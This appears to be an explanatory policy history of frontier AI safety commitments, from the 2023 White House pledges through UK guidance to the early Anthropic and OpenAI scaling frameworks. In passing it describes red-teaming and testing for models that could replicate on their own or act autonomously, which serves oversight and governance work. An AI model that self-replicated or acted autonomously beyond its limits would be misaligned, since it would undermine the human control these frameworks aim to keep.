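# Origins of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from Bletchley Park to Seoul

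## Voluntary pledges and the White House list of July 2023

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises made by 16 AI companies. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a framework for dealing with severe risks from its most advanced models, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

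The companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, and included OpenAI, Google, Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government's press release of that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists as forerunners the agreements with companies at the Bletchley Park summit six months earlier, the Hiroshima code of conduct, and the "US Voluntary Commitments". The American pledges, which the White House obtained in July 2023, are the oldest of these, and all eight of their items reappear in the Seoul text. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces that text.

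### The terms

Frontier AI means highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The wording comes from a UK government discussion paper that set the scope of the Bletchley summit and gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. The definition sets no threshold for model size or test scores, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI when better models appear.

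Red-teaming is testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. A tester might pose as someone planning a cyberattack and keep rephrasing requests until the model helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term in its glossary to also include searching for a model's limitations and potential for misuse.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training consists largely of adjusting them, and running the model means calculating with them, so anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them closely.

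A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and usually carries penalties. A government guideline is advice, and nobody signs it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, for example, lists practices for companies to consider and states that it is not "government policy that must be enacted". A company drafts its own policy alone and can rewrite it alone, whereas in a voluntary commitment several companies make the same promise in the same words, often to a government. The Seoul text combines the two, since it is a shared promise that each company will write its own policy.

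Soon after the July announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke its pledge. The FTC can pursue firms whose public statements mislead consumers, and it has pursued firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. The argument is stronger for pledges of checkable acts, such as the testing and public reporting Kelley Drye pointed to, than for a promise to "prioritize" something. Because the offence would be misleading the public rather than building a dangerous model, the FTC would probably have little to act on if a company openly withdrew its pledge.

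### The eight items

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies agreed to the White House list: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight items under three headings.

| Heading | Item | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1. Red-teaming | To test models, partly with independent experts, for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, tool use and control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias |
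| Safety | 2. Information sharing | To join a forum for shared standards, and to work toward exchanging information with each other and with governments on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards |
| Security | 3. Model weights | To protect unreleased weights through secure storage, limits on staff access and a programme for detecting insider threats |
| Security | 4. Outside reports of flaws | To offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses, or to add AI systems to existing bug bounty programmes |
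| Trust | 5. Marking AI content | To develop watermarks or provenance data for AI-generated audio and images, and tools for checking them |
| Trust | 6. Public reporting | To publish a report with each significant new model on its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety evaluations |
| Trust | 7. Research on societal risks | To give priority to work on bias, discrimination and privacy, and to protect children |
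| Trust | 8. Public benefit | To build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about AI |

The items vary considerably in how demanding they are. The red-teaming item lists dangers that testers can check for, including a model's capacity to copy itself. The information-sharing item was followed up within five days, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety practices. Items 7 and 8 are closer to statements of good intent. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the Centre for the Governance of AI, also notes that item 5 leaves out text, the form of AI output best suited to written disinformation.

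Meta, one of the signatories, gave away the weights of its Llama 2 model. Strictly speaking, this did not contradict item 3, which is a promise to protect only proprietary and unreleased weights from theft and leaks. When the magazine Fortune (2023) asked Meta how it reconciled open release with a promise of weight security, a spokesperson replied that open release spreads the benefits of AI and lets an open community find and fix vulnerabilities. The list does not address when a company should deliberately publish its weights, which Ee and O’Brien counted among its most notable omissions.

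Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Announcing the second round, the White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" and named 20 countries it had consulted while developing them, including the UK and South Korea, which later co-hosted the Seoul summit. The announcement does not specify what either government contributed, but both knew of the American list well before they wrote their own. Nine of the 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments had already made the White House pledges, including all seven from July.

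The list has no expiry date. Instead, the companies "intend" the pledges to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. This clause fits the idea of a bridge, but it leaves open which country's regulations would count and who would decide whether the issues match. These gaps matter more now than they did in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, treats California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as relevant to the same company practices, and one could argue either way about whether such rules have ended the pledges.

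At least one signatory, Anthropic, has not treated the 2023 pledges as over. It removed them from its website in early 2025, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), but its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still meant to honour them. Anthropic maintains a page on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026.

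### Which models the pledges covered

Five of the eight items (red-teaming, model weights, outside reports, marking content and public reporting) apply only to models "within scope". The July text limits that scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", for example models stronger than any released at the time. The released models it names include OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2.

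If one of the seven companies had finished a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023, when GPT-4 was still the strongest model on the market, the pledges would not have covered it, because they applied only to models that exceeded the frontier. The company could have released the model with no red-teaming and no public report without breaking its pledge.

One argument for the exemption is that a second model as capable as GPT-4 may add little danger when GPT-4 is already on sale. Specialists call this added danger marginal risk. But the argument holds only if the second model has equally good safeguards. If a company tested its model less, or published the weights so that anyone could remove the safeguards, the model could add a lot of risk without having any new capabilities.

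The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced. The table compares both versions with the UK's definition of frontier AI, again with GPT-4 as the best model available.

| New model | July scope | September scope | UK definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than any model yet made | Covered | Covered | Covered |
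| Equal to GPT-4, from a company whose earlier models were weaker | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Equal to GPT-4, from a company that already had a model that good | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Better than its maker's earlier models, but well short of GPT-4 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The September wording closes part of the gap for companies that are catching up. It also covers modest upgrades by small developers, which are unlikely to pose the severe risks. Other changes loosened the text. Testers now had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and a new sentence was added to recognise that companies with different roles have different responsibilities. The September text does not specify whether the first seven companies also took on the new scope.

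It is also unclear whether "current" in the July clause means the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier on the day of each release. On the second reading, the pledges bind a company fully only while it is in the lead, because a rival's stronger release puts all weaker models out of scope. Because the clause covers only models that are more powerful "overall", it would exclude a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre elsewhere.

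### What the list left out

Even for a model within its scope, the list does not settle whether the company may release it. Item 1 obliges the company to red-team the model, and item 6 obliges it to publish a report, leaving out whatever would be irresponsible to disclose. But if red-teaming showed that the model gave real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, no item would oblige the company to hold it back. If the company released the model, a critic could fairly cite the preamble, which mentions a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public. But the text has no measure of "safe", so the company could answer that it judged the model safe enough.

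The list does not include a risk threshold, meaning a level of risk that a company says it will not exceed, or a condition for stopping when a model reaches it. Ee and O'Brien saw the gap within days of the announcement and pointed out that the list did not even require anyone to brief senior managers on red-team results before a decision to release.

The pledges took effect immediately but set no deadlines, including for the bounty schemes, the insider threat programmes and the watermarks. The watermarking pledge applies only to systems introduced after a company has developed its watermarking method, so a company that never finished one would never have to watermark anything. The companies did not have to publish a plan either. The reports under item 6 describe a model once it is ready for release, whereas the Seoul companies had to set out, by the next summit, what they would do about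 a model that did not yet exist.

The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), noted that the list also had no enforcement mechanism, no common set of tests, and no rule on how often or in how much detail companies must report. The firm still judged it the administration's most serious step yet towards a regulatory structure for AI. Jeff Zients, then White House chief of staff, seems to have recognised these weaknesses. In an interview that Michigan Public (2023) carried, he promised to use every lever the federal government had, and added that "we do need legislation".

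### How far the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest test of the pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies: the 15 from 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. They broke the eight items into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has an insider threat detection programme. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

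The average score was 54 percent in the published paper's abstract and 53.3 percent in its results section. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 44.6 percent.

Companies did worst on model weight security, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none earned full marks. The abstract gives the average as 17 percent and the results section as 22.9 percent, but only the lower figure fits the paper's scores for individual companies. Companies did best on marking AI content, with an average of 92.2 percent, but that figure is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9 percent.

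A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, which does not show that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues note that, apart from the public reporting item, the companies had not promised to publish proof, and a firm may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some of the eleven companies hardly develop models of their own. The researchers also scored each company on its flagship model, which the July scope clause may not have covered.

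High scores also need careful interpretation, because they measure what companies disclosed and do not show what the pledges changed. Every company earned the point for reporting its models' capabilities, which companies have commercial reasons to do anyway, and many firms were red-teaming before July 2023. Wang and colleagues saw the underlying fault in the design of the pledges, since the White House had set up no way to monitor them or inform the public about them. They proposed that companies making such promises in future should publish an account of what they had done about each one after six months.

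## The UK's request for safety policies and its guidance paper

In September 2023, two months after the White House announcement, UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan wrote to leading AI companies asking each to publish a safety policy describing its own safety practices. This was close to the progress accounts that Wang and colleagues would later recommend. The first replies came out on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley Park summit opened. On the same day, Donelan's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a paper on what such a policy might contain.

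### Why the UK asked instead of legislating

In March 2023 the UK government set out its approach to AI in a white paper, a policy statement that often comes before legislation. The paper left AI to existing regulators, who would govern how people use the technology rather than how companies build it. The government said "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on the large models behind chatbots, because early rules might stifle innovation and slow adoption.

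*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how pressure to go further grew within weeks. An open letter, signed by the British entrepreneur Ian Hogarth among others, called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June and put Hogarth in charge of the government's AI taskforce. Three of the companies that later received Donelan's request had therefore encouraged the summit that the request was meant to support.

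On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. Four concerned a shared understanding of the risks, international collaboration, joint research and the public benefits of AI. The other was to work out "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take" to make frontier AI safer. The government sent its request that month, probably because ministers needed to know what companies were already doing before they could discuss what companies should do.

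Timing also favoured a request over legislation. In a written statement to Parliament on 19 September, the UK government described its approach to regulation as iterative and said it would wait for the summit's outcomes before responding to the white paper consultation. In *Emerging processes*, DSIT presented the request as an example of the white paper's flexible approach, because it was aimed at the companies with the riskiest models while good practice was still developing.

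Sunak defended this position in a speech on 26 October. He said the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also said the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". Asking companies to describe their own safety practices relies on that to some extent. Sunak's remedy was the AI Safety Institute, a new government body that would test models itself.

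### Six companies or seven

The UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, dates Donelan's request to "last month". Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) also puts it in September, and neither document gives the day. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) contains answers the company had sent in a letter dated 5 October. The government therefore had at least one full reply about three weeks before the public did.

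DSIT counted six companies in the release: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK government's policy page has the same publication date but links to a seventh policy, from the chatbot developer Inflection. Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) is dated 30 October, three days after the release. The most likely explanation is that Inflection answered late and DSIT added its policy to the page without changing the publication date. With Inflection included, the list matches the seven companies that made the White House pledges in July.

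Several companies treated the request as a continuation of those pledges. Microsoft presented its reply, *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), as an update on what it had done since July, and noted in each section which White House promise the UK's question related to.

### The nine processes

DSIT organised its paper around nine "processes", each with suggested practices. DSIT said six of them came from commitments leading companies made in July 2023. The table matches those six with the items on the White House list and gives an example of DSIT's suggestions for each.

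| Process | White House item | Example of a suggested practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | None | Set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause |
| 2. Model evaluations and red-teaming | 1 | Let outside testers examine a version without safeguards |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | 2 and 6 | Explain to government, before training, why the risk is acceptable |
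| 4. Security controls, including model weights | 3 | Extend security to infrastructure and suppliers |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 4 | Accept reports of tricks that get round a model's safeguards |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | 5 | Explore watermarks and databases of AI output |
| 7. Research on risks posed by AI | 7 | Work with outside researchers on effects on society |
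| 8. Preventing and monitoring misuse | None | Plan for worst-case misuse |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | None | Remove training data likely to add dangerous capabilities |

DSIT dropped the eighth White House item, on building AI for the public benefit, but Google DeepMind still ended its reply with a section called "AI for Good". DSIT also asked for more on several of the items it kept. On red-teaming, for example, it suggested giving outside experts enough time, the means to retrain the model for testing, and freedom to discuss their results unless disclosure would do harm.

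Responsible capability scaling comes first in the paper, but DSIT stated that the order did not reflect importance. The UK government called the paper a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies at the cutting edge. It did not recommend any particular combination of practices, and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. No rule or promise required companies to adopt all of the practices.

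### How responsible capability scaling was meant to work

Responsible capability scaling is DSIT's name for deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable and tying safeguards, or a pause, to each level of risk. DSIT divided it into seven practices:

1. Assess a model's risks before developing or deploying it, and keep monitoring afterwards.
2. Set risk thresholds in advance.
3. Commit in advance to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards have been applied.
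4. Fit the safeguards to each stage of development and release, allowing for uses that nobody intended.
5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready.
6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Make named people inside the company accountable, and let outsiders verify that the company follows its policy.

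DSIT gave the example of a company that wants to avoid deploying a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. The company would first turn this aim into a test, such as whether the model can break into a practice network without help. The test should be precise enough that observers with the same information would agree on the result. The company would also set a lower warning level, so that a sudden jump in ability would not take the model past the threshold unnoticed.

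When a model reached the threshold, the company would tell the government and propose safeguards. It would then apply them, check how much risk remained, and inform the government again before release. It would release the model on a small scale first, because a company can withdraw an online service but not published weights. If the safeguards were not ready, it would halt training or restrict access, having warned its customers that this might happen.

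DSIT's guidance is weak on how to test whether a company has crossed its own risk thresholds. DSIT wanted observable results that outsiders could check, but it conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably. It therefore advised companies to weigh other evidence too, such as expert forecasts and unexpected behaviour. That is sensible, but relying more on judgement makes it harder for outsiders to show that a company has crossed a threshold. DSIT also left companies to decide where to set the thresholds, though it mentioned reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" as one possible standard.

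*Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the think tank IAPS, later used DSIT's practices to examine Anthropic's policy. According to IAPS's summary, one of its main recommendations was that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that others can verify. During the week of the summit, the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe argued in *Figuring on Biggering* that proposals of this kind could not be trusted to produce an honest assessment of AI risk. The strongest answer to him in DSIT's paper is the outside verification in practice 7, but companies were free to leave that out.

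The practices also differ in how firmly they would bind a company. Under practice 5, a company only has to be ready to pause. Practice 3 is stricter and closer to what the companies later promised in Seoul, because a company commits to taking certain steps only if the safeguards are in place.

Google DeepMind drew on the paper when it wrote its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024. The framework's first footnote cites the paper, along with the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

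### The Cambridge-led review

DSIT hoped that its paper would help outsiders to interpret and compare the companies' policies. A group led from the University of Cambridge did so within four days. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues split DSIT's paper into 42 practices and scored six companies on each. A policy earned two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to meet it, for a maximum of 84. The 15 reviewers included specialists in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and security, and at least two people assigned or checked every score.

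| Company | Score | Grade | Stronger area | Where it lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Capability scaling | Data audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Control over access to training data | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Security | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Physical security of data centres | Reporting and information sharing |
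| Meta | 48% | F | Research on risks | Weight security and misuse monitoring |

DSIT's press release had said that "several" companies were already putting capability scaling into action. The reviewers found that only Anthropic had published a policy on it, which it did on 19 September. In the *Responsible Capability Scaling* section of its reply, Anthropic said it was "heartened" by the government's support for the idea and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

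None of the six companies met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data, or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, so the reviewers suspected that DSIT had worded it too loosely.

The scores support only a rough ordering of the companies. OpenAI's 74 percent and Microsoft's 75 percent differ by one point out of 84, so they would have been equal if a reviewer had changed one of OpenAI's "maybe" ratings to "meets". Every practice also carried the same weight, so if the seven scaling practices each counted as one of the 42, a company with no thresholds and no plan to pause could still have scored 83 percent, more than any of the six achieved.

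The reviewers also scored what companies had written about themselves. Anthropic lost marks on data audits partly because it seemed to have read the question as being about users' data. Amazon's reply was short. Google DeepMind lost marks because its scaling policy was unfinished, though its reply described a fairly detailed plan. The company was considering sorting models into risk categories before training, checking during training that they did not outperform predictions, and letting an expert committee decide whether to relax the safeguards afterwards.

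Meta scored low for a different reason. Several of the practices depend on a developer running its model as a service and being able to monitor or withdraw it, which Meta could not do once it had released the weights. The score accurately reflects Meta's lack of these controls, but it does not show whether open release was a mistake. DSIT noted that open models bring significant benefits, including for safety research.

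Another problem with the review is its title, which calls the 42 practices the government's "best practice." Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also wrote that companies should be following them, but DSIT had offered them as options. At least one company, Anthropic, had also written its answers before the paper came out, although DSIT did consult companies while preparing it. A score of 75 percent therefore means that a company's text covered about three quarters of the suggested practices, not that the company failed to meet a quarter of its obligations.

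### Microsoft's answer on scaling

Microsoft's reply is the hardest to judge. On capability scaling, Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's "Risk-Informed Development Policy" and said that the two companies' replies should be read together. The reply from OpenAI (2023) confirmed that the policy was still in development, and OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed writing it among a new team's tasks. Readers who followed Microsoft's reference in October 2023 would have found a list of planned contents but no thresholds.

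Microsoft had a reasonable case for answering this way. OpenAI used Microsoft's computers to train the frontier models that Microsoft sold, and the company that trains a model is best placed to decide when training should stop. Microsoft also described the Deployment Safety Board it had run jointly with OpenAI since 2021. Models above certain capability thresholds had to pass the board's review before release, and GPT-4 had gone through this review.

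But the board covered only part of what DSIT had asked about. OpenAI explained that the board dealt with decisions to deploy a model, not earlier ones such as whether to train a model of a given capability. Microsoft did not disclose the thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had reached one. Microsoft also wrote in its reply about highly capable models it might train itself, which a policy written by OpenAI would not obviously cover.

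A later news report also raised doubts about the board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* summarises a New Yorker investigation which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed the test. It did not confirm the missing clearance, which rests on the New Yorker's reporting. If the report is right, the reviewers could not have found the lapse, because they had only the companies' own descriptions to work from.

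OpenAI released its policy, renamed the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported. This was about seven weeks after Microsoft's 2023 reply, which had pointed to the policy. Microsoft did not publish its own thresholds until February 2025, about 16 months after the reply, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

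### Transparency or independent assessment

On the eve of the summit, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to the request. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (So8res, 2023), he found most of the UK's questions reasonable but thought that some things were "glaringly missing, like independent risk assessments". He argued that what matters is how companies behave, and that written answers are poor evidence of this because every company will say it is being careful enough.

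Soares proposed that a panel of independent actuaries, the specialists who calculate risks for insurers, estimate how much danger each company's work posed to the world. Governments would use the estimates to decide whether the company could continue. He also asked what would happen if smaller groups were only slightly behind the leading companies when those companies' tests showed it was unsafe to go on. Neither a policy that binds one company nor anything in DSIT's seven scaling practices solves that problem.

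The government's case was more limited. Hogarth called greater transparency about safety policies "a first step towards providing assurance" that companies were developing AI responsibly, and Donelan described the publications as the start of a conversation. The options in DSIT's guidance paper also included testing by outside experts, audits of training data and external verification of scaling policies. But the UK left companies to decide whether to invite this independent scrutiny, and gave nobody the task of judging a company's overall risk. The AI Safety Institute would partly fill that gap by testing models, though it had no legal power to stop a release.

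The Cambridge-led review gives each side some support. Because the policies were public, outsiders could identify within days the five of the six companies that had no published scaling policy. That was a real gain from a request that required little of the government. But the reviewers could not tell whether Anthropic, at 82 percent, was running less risk than Meta, at 48 percent, which was the question Soares wanted answered.

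All six companies have since published frontier safety policies, and METR listed them among twelve developers that had done so. Inflection is not on that list. The six companies' policies cannot be attributed to the UK's request alone, because by then the companies had also promised in Seoul to publish such a framework.

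## Risk thresholds in Anthropic's and OpenAI's early frameworks

Anthropic's scaling policy, the only one the Cambridge-led reviewers found, is based on conditional commitments, which are missing from the White House list. Anthropic promises that if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, the company will either have specified safeguards in place or stop work on the model.

The evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents are generally called safety frameworks.

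### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers stronger safeguards, whereas a risk threshold limits the risk itself.

Suppose a model has the ability to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but it refuses to do so, and its developer blocks users who try to trick it. The model has crossed a capability threshold because it has that ability. Whether it has also crossed a risk threshold depends on how well the refusals and blocks work, who has access, and whether someone could steal the weights and remove the safeguards.

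Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds, since the tester mainly needs the model. But they limit risk only if the safeguards attached to them are good enough. A risk threshold addresses the danger directly, which requires someone to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

### ARC Evals' proposal

ARC Evals belonged to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, and specialised in testing whether models could act and spread on their own. It set out its idea in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a page dated 26 September and edited a month later. It said a good policy would name the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, the protections needed, the tests that give early warning, and the company's response if protections fall behind. The policy would also let outsiders check whether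 the company was following it.

ARC Evals proposed two conditions for a model that could help with biological weapons. First, users must be unable to get that help from the model. If the developer could not ensure this, it should not deploy the model, even internally. Second, the developer's security must be strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If it was not, the developer should secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

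ARC Evals also addressed self-replication, which the White House signatories had promised to test for. If tests showed that a model could self-replicate and security was too weak, ARC Evals suggested confining the model to extremely secure settings, pausing further development, or both. It thought a policy might require an indefinite pause for a model that could cause human extinction, or one that could automate AI research and so hasten the development of such a model.

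### Anthropic's safety levels

The original policy of Anthropic (2023) took effect on 19 September. It covered catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, whether through misuse or through the model acting autonomously. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms:

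- ASL-1 models obviously pose no risk of catastrophe. A chess program is an example.
- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities, but their help is too unreliable, or too easy to find elsewhere, to matter much. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model here.
- ASL-3 models substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to replicate on their own.
- ASL-4 had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write its warning tests before training an ASL-3 model.

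These are capability thresholds. Anthropic judged a model by its underlying knowledge, because anyone who stole the model could probably train away its refusals for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. It measured added danger against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and excluded other companies' language models from that baseline. Unlike the White House list, it therefore did not exempt models that merely matched a rival's.

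Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to have its warning tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, the next test would come at no more than two thirds of the danger level, so training could continue safely during testing.

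If a model triggered a test before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume after showing that the test had been too cautious and updating the policy, or after putting the measures in place. If a model had already overshot the level, staff would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw compliance and reported to the board and the trust every quarter.

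### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scores a model as low, medium, high or critical on each of four dangers, once before safeguards and once after. The score before safeguards works like a capability threshold, since a high score triggers tighter security. OpenAI's two main limits are risk thresholds because they apply to the score after safeguards, which measures residual risk.

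| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; autonomy and replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy |
| Testing | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including every twofold rise in effective compute |
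| Further training stops if | The model nears a level whose security measures are not ready | Risk after safeguards is critical |
| Release must wait until | Expert red-teamers fail to get seriously dangerous help (ASL-3) | Risk after safeguards is medium or low |
| Who decides | The board approves changes to the rules; a named officer oversees compliance | The chief executive or a delegate decides; the board can reverse the decision |

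OpenAI also set up a Safety Advisory Group to recommend action, but the company's leadership appointed its members and could make decisions without it. The framework describes pausing development or deployment as a last resort that might be necessary.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomes the document but finds it vague in places and its critical thresholds too high. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI for "adopting" a framework whose tests were only illustrations. The sample scorecard supports this criticism, since it shows "X%" in place of results, and OpenAI had decided what each score would require before deciding how to measure it.

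### A model that helps make a biological weapon

Suppose tests show that a new model can guide someone who has taken an introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon, with far better help than a search engine gives.

Anthropic would classify this model as ASL-3. Before training it further, the company would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. It would also have to restrict knowledge of its training methods to staff who needed it, and define the warning signs for ASL-4.

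Before release, world-class experts would have to attack the model with its safeguards switched on, probably for many dozens of hours on each topic, and fail to get help that significantly enabled a catastrophe. Anthropic would also need automatic detection of misuse and a fast process for fixing newly found weaknesses. Monitoring also covered use by its own staff. If Anthropic wanted to publish the weights, the experts would test that form of release too, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model might be unable to pass.

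At OpenAI, the same model would score high before safeguards. The company would have to strengthen its security against theft but could continue training, because only a critical score after safeguards would stop development. Before release, it would have to bring the score down to medium, for example by training the model to refuse or by restricting access to trusted users. OpenAI defined deployment as release for external impact, so its limit on deployment did not clearly cover use by its own employees.

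The two companies could also disagree about whether a model was dangerous enough to restrict. If a model meaningfully helped only experts, and only with known weapons, OpenAI would score it medium and could release it as it was. Anthropic's definition did not separate experts from beginners, so the same model would reach ASL-3 if its help substantially raised the risk of catastrophe. If a model enabled anyone at all to make a known weapon, OpenAI would score it critical before safeguards and would have to halt development, apart from safety work, until safeguards lowered the score to high.

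### Who influenced whom

Anthropic's policy drew on ARC Evals' work, although ARC Evals published its own page a week later. Anthropic wrote in the policy that its commitments followed the spirit of the framework Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. In its announcement the same day, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating that framework and said it "inspired our approach".

The UK's part is harder to establish. Donelan sent her request the same month Anthropic published its policy, but without an exact date for the request, it is unclear which came first. Anthropic credited "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US, without naming any. In its reply to the UK, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for responsible capability scaling, agreed that a protocol for it was key to managing risk, and wrote that "this motivated" its policy. "This" could refer to the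 government's support, but it more naturally refers to Anthropic's own view that such a protocol was key.

The evidence of a link between ARC Evals and the UK government is stronger. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting "several parties" on responsible scaling. In a footnote to those words, it cited a speech by Donelan, Anthropic's announcement and a California state senator's press release. ARC Evals had probably been in contact with the UK government, though it did not state this in the footnote. DSIT's October guidance then used the same basic design under almost the same name. The documents do not show who suggested this to DSIT, or whether it came through ARC Evals, Anthropic or both.

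OpenAI acknowledged other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked to ARC Evals' page. It presented its framework as a way of meeting its White House commitments and did not mention the UK's request. Google DeepMind's framework, which cites DSIT as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, defines "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It provides for pausing work or adding other precautions if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready.

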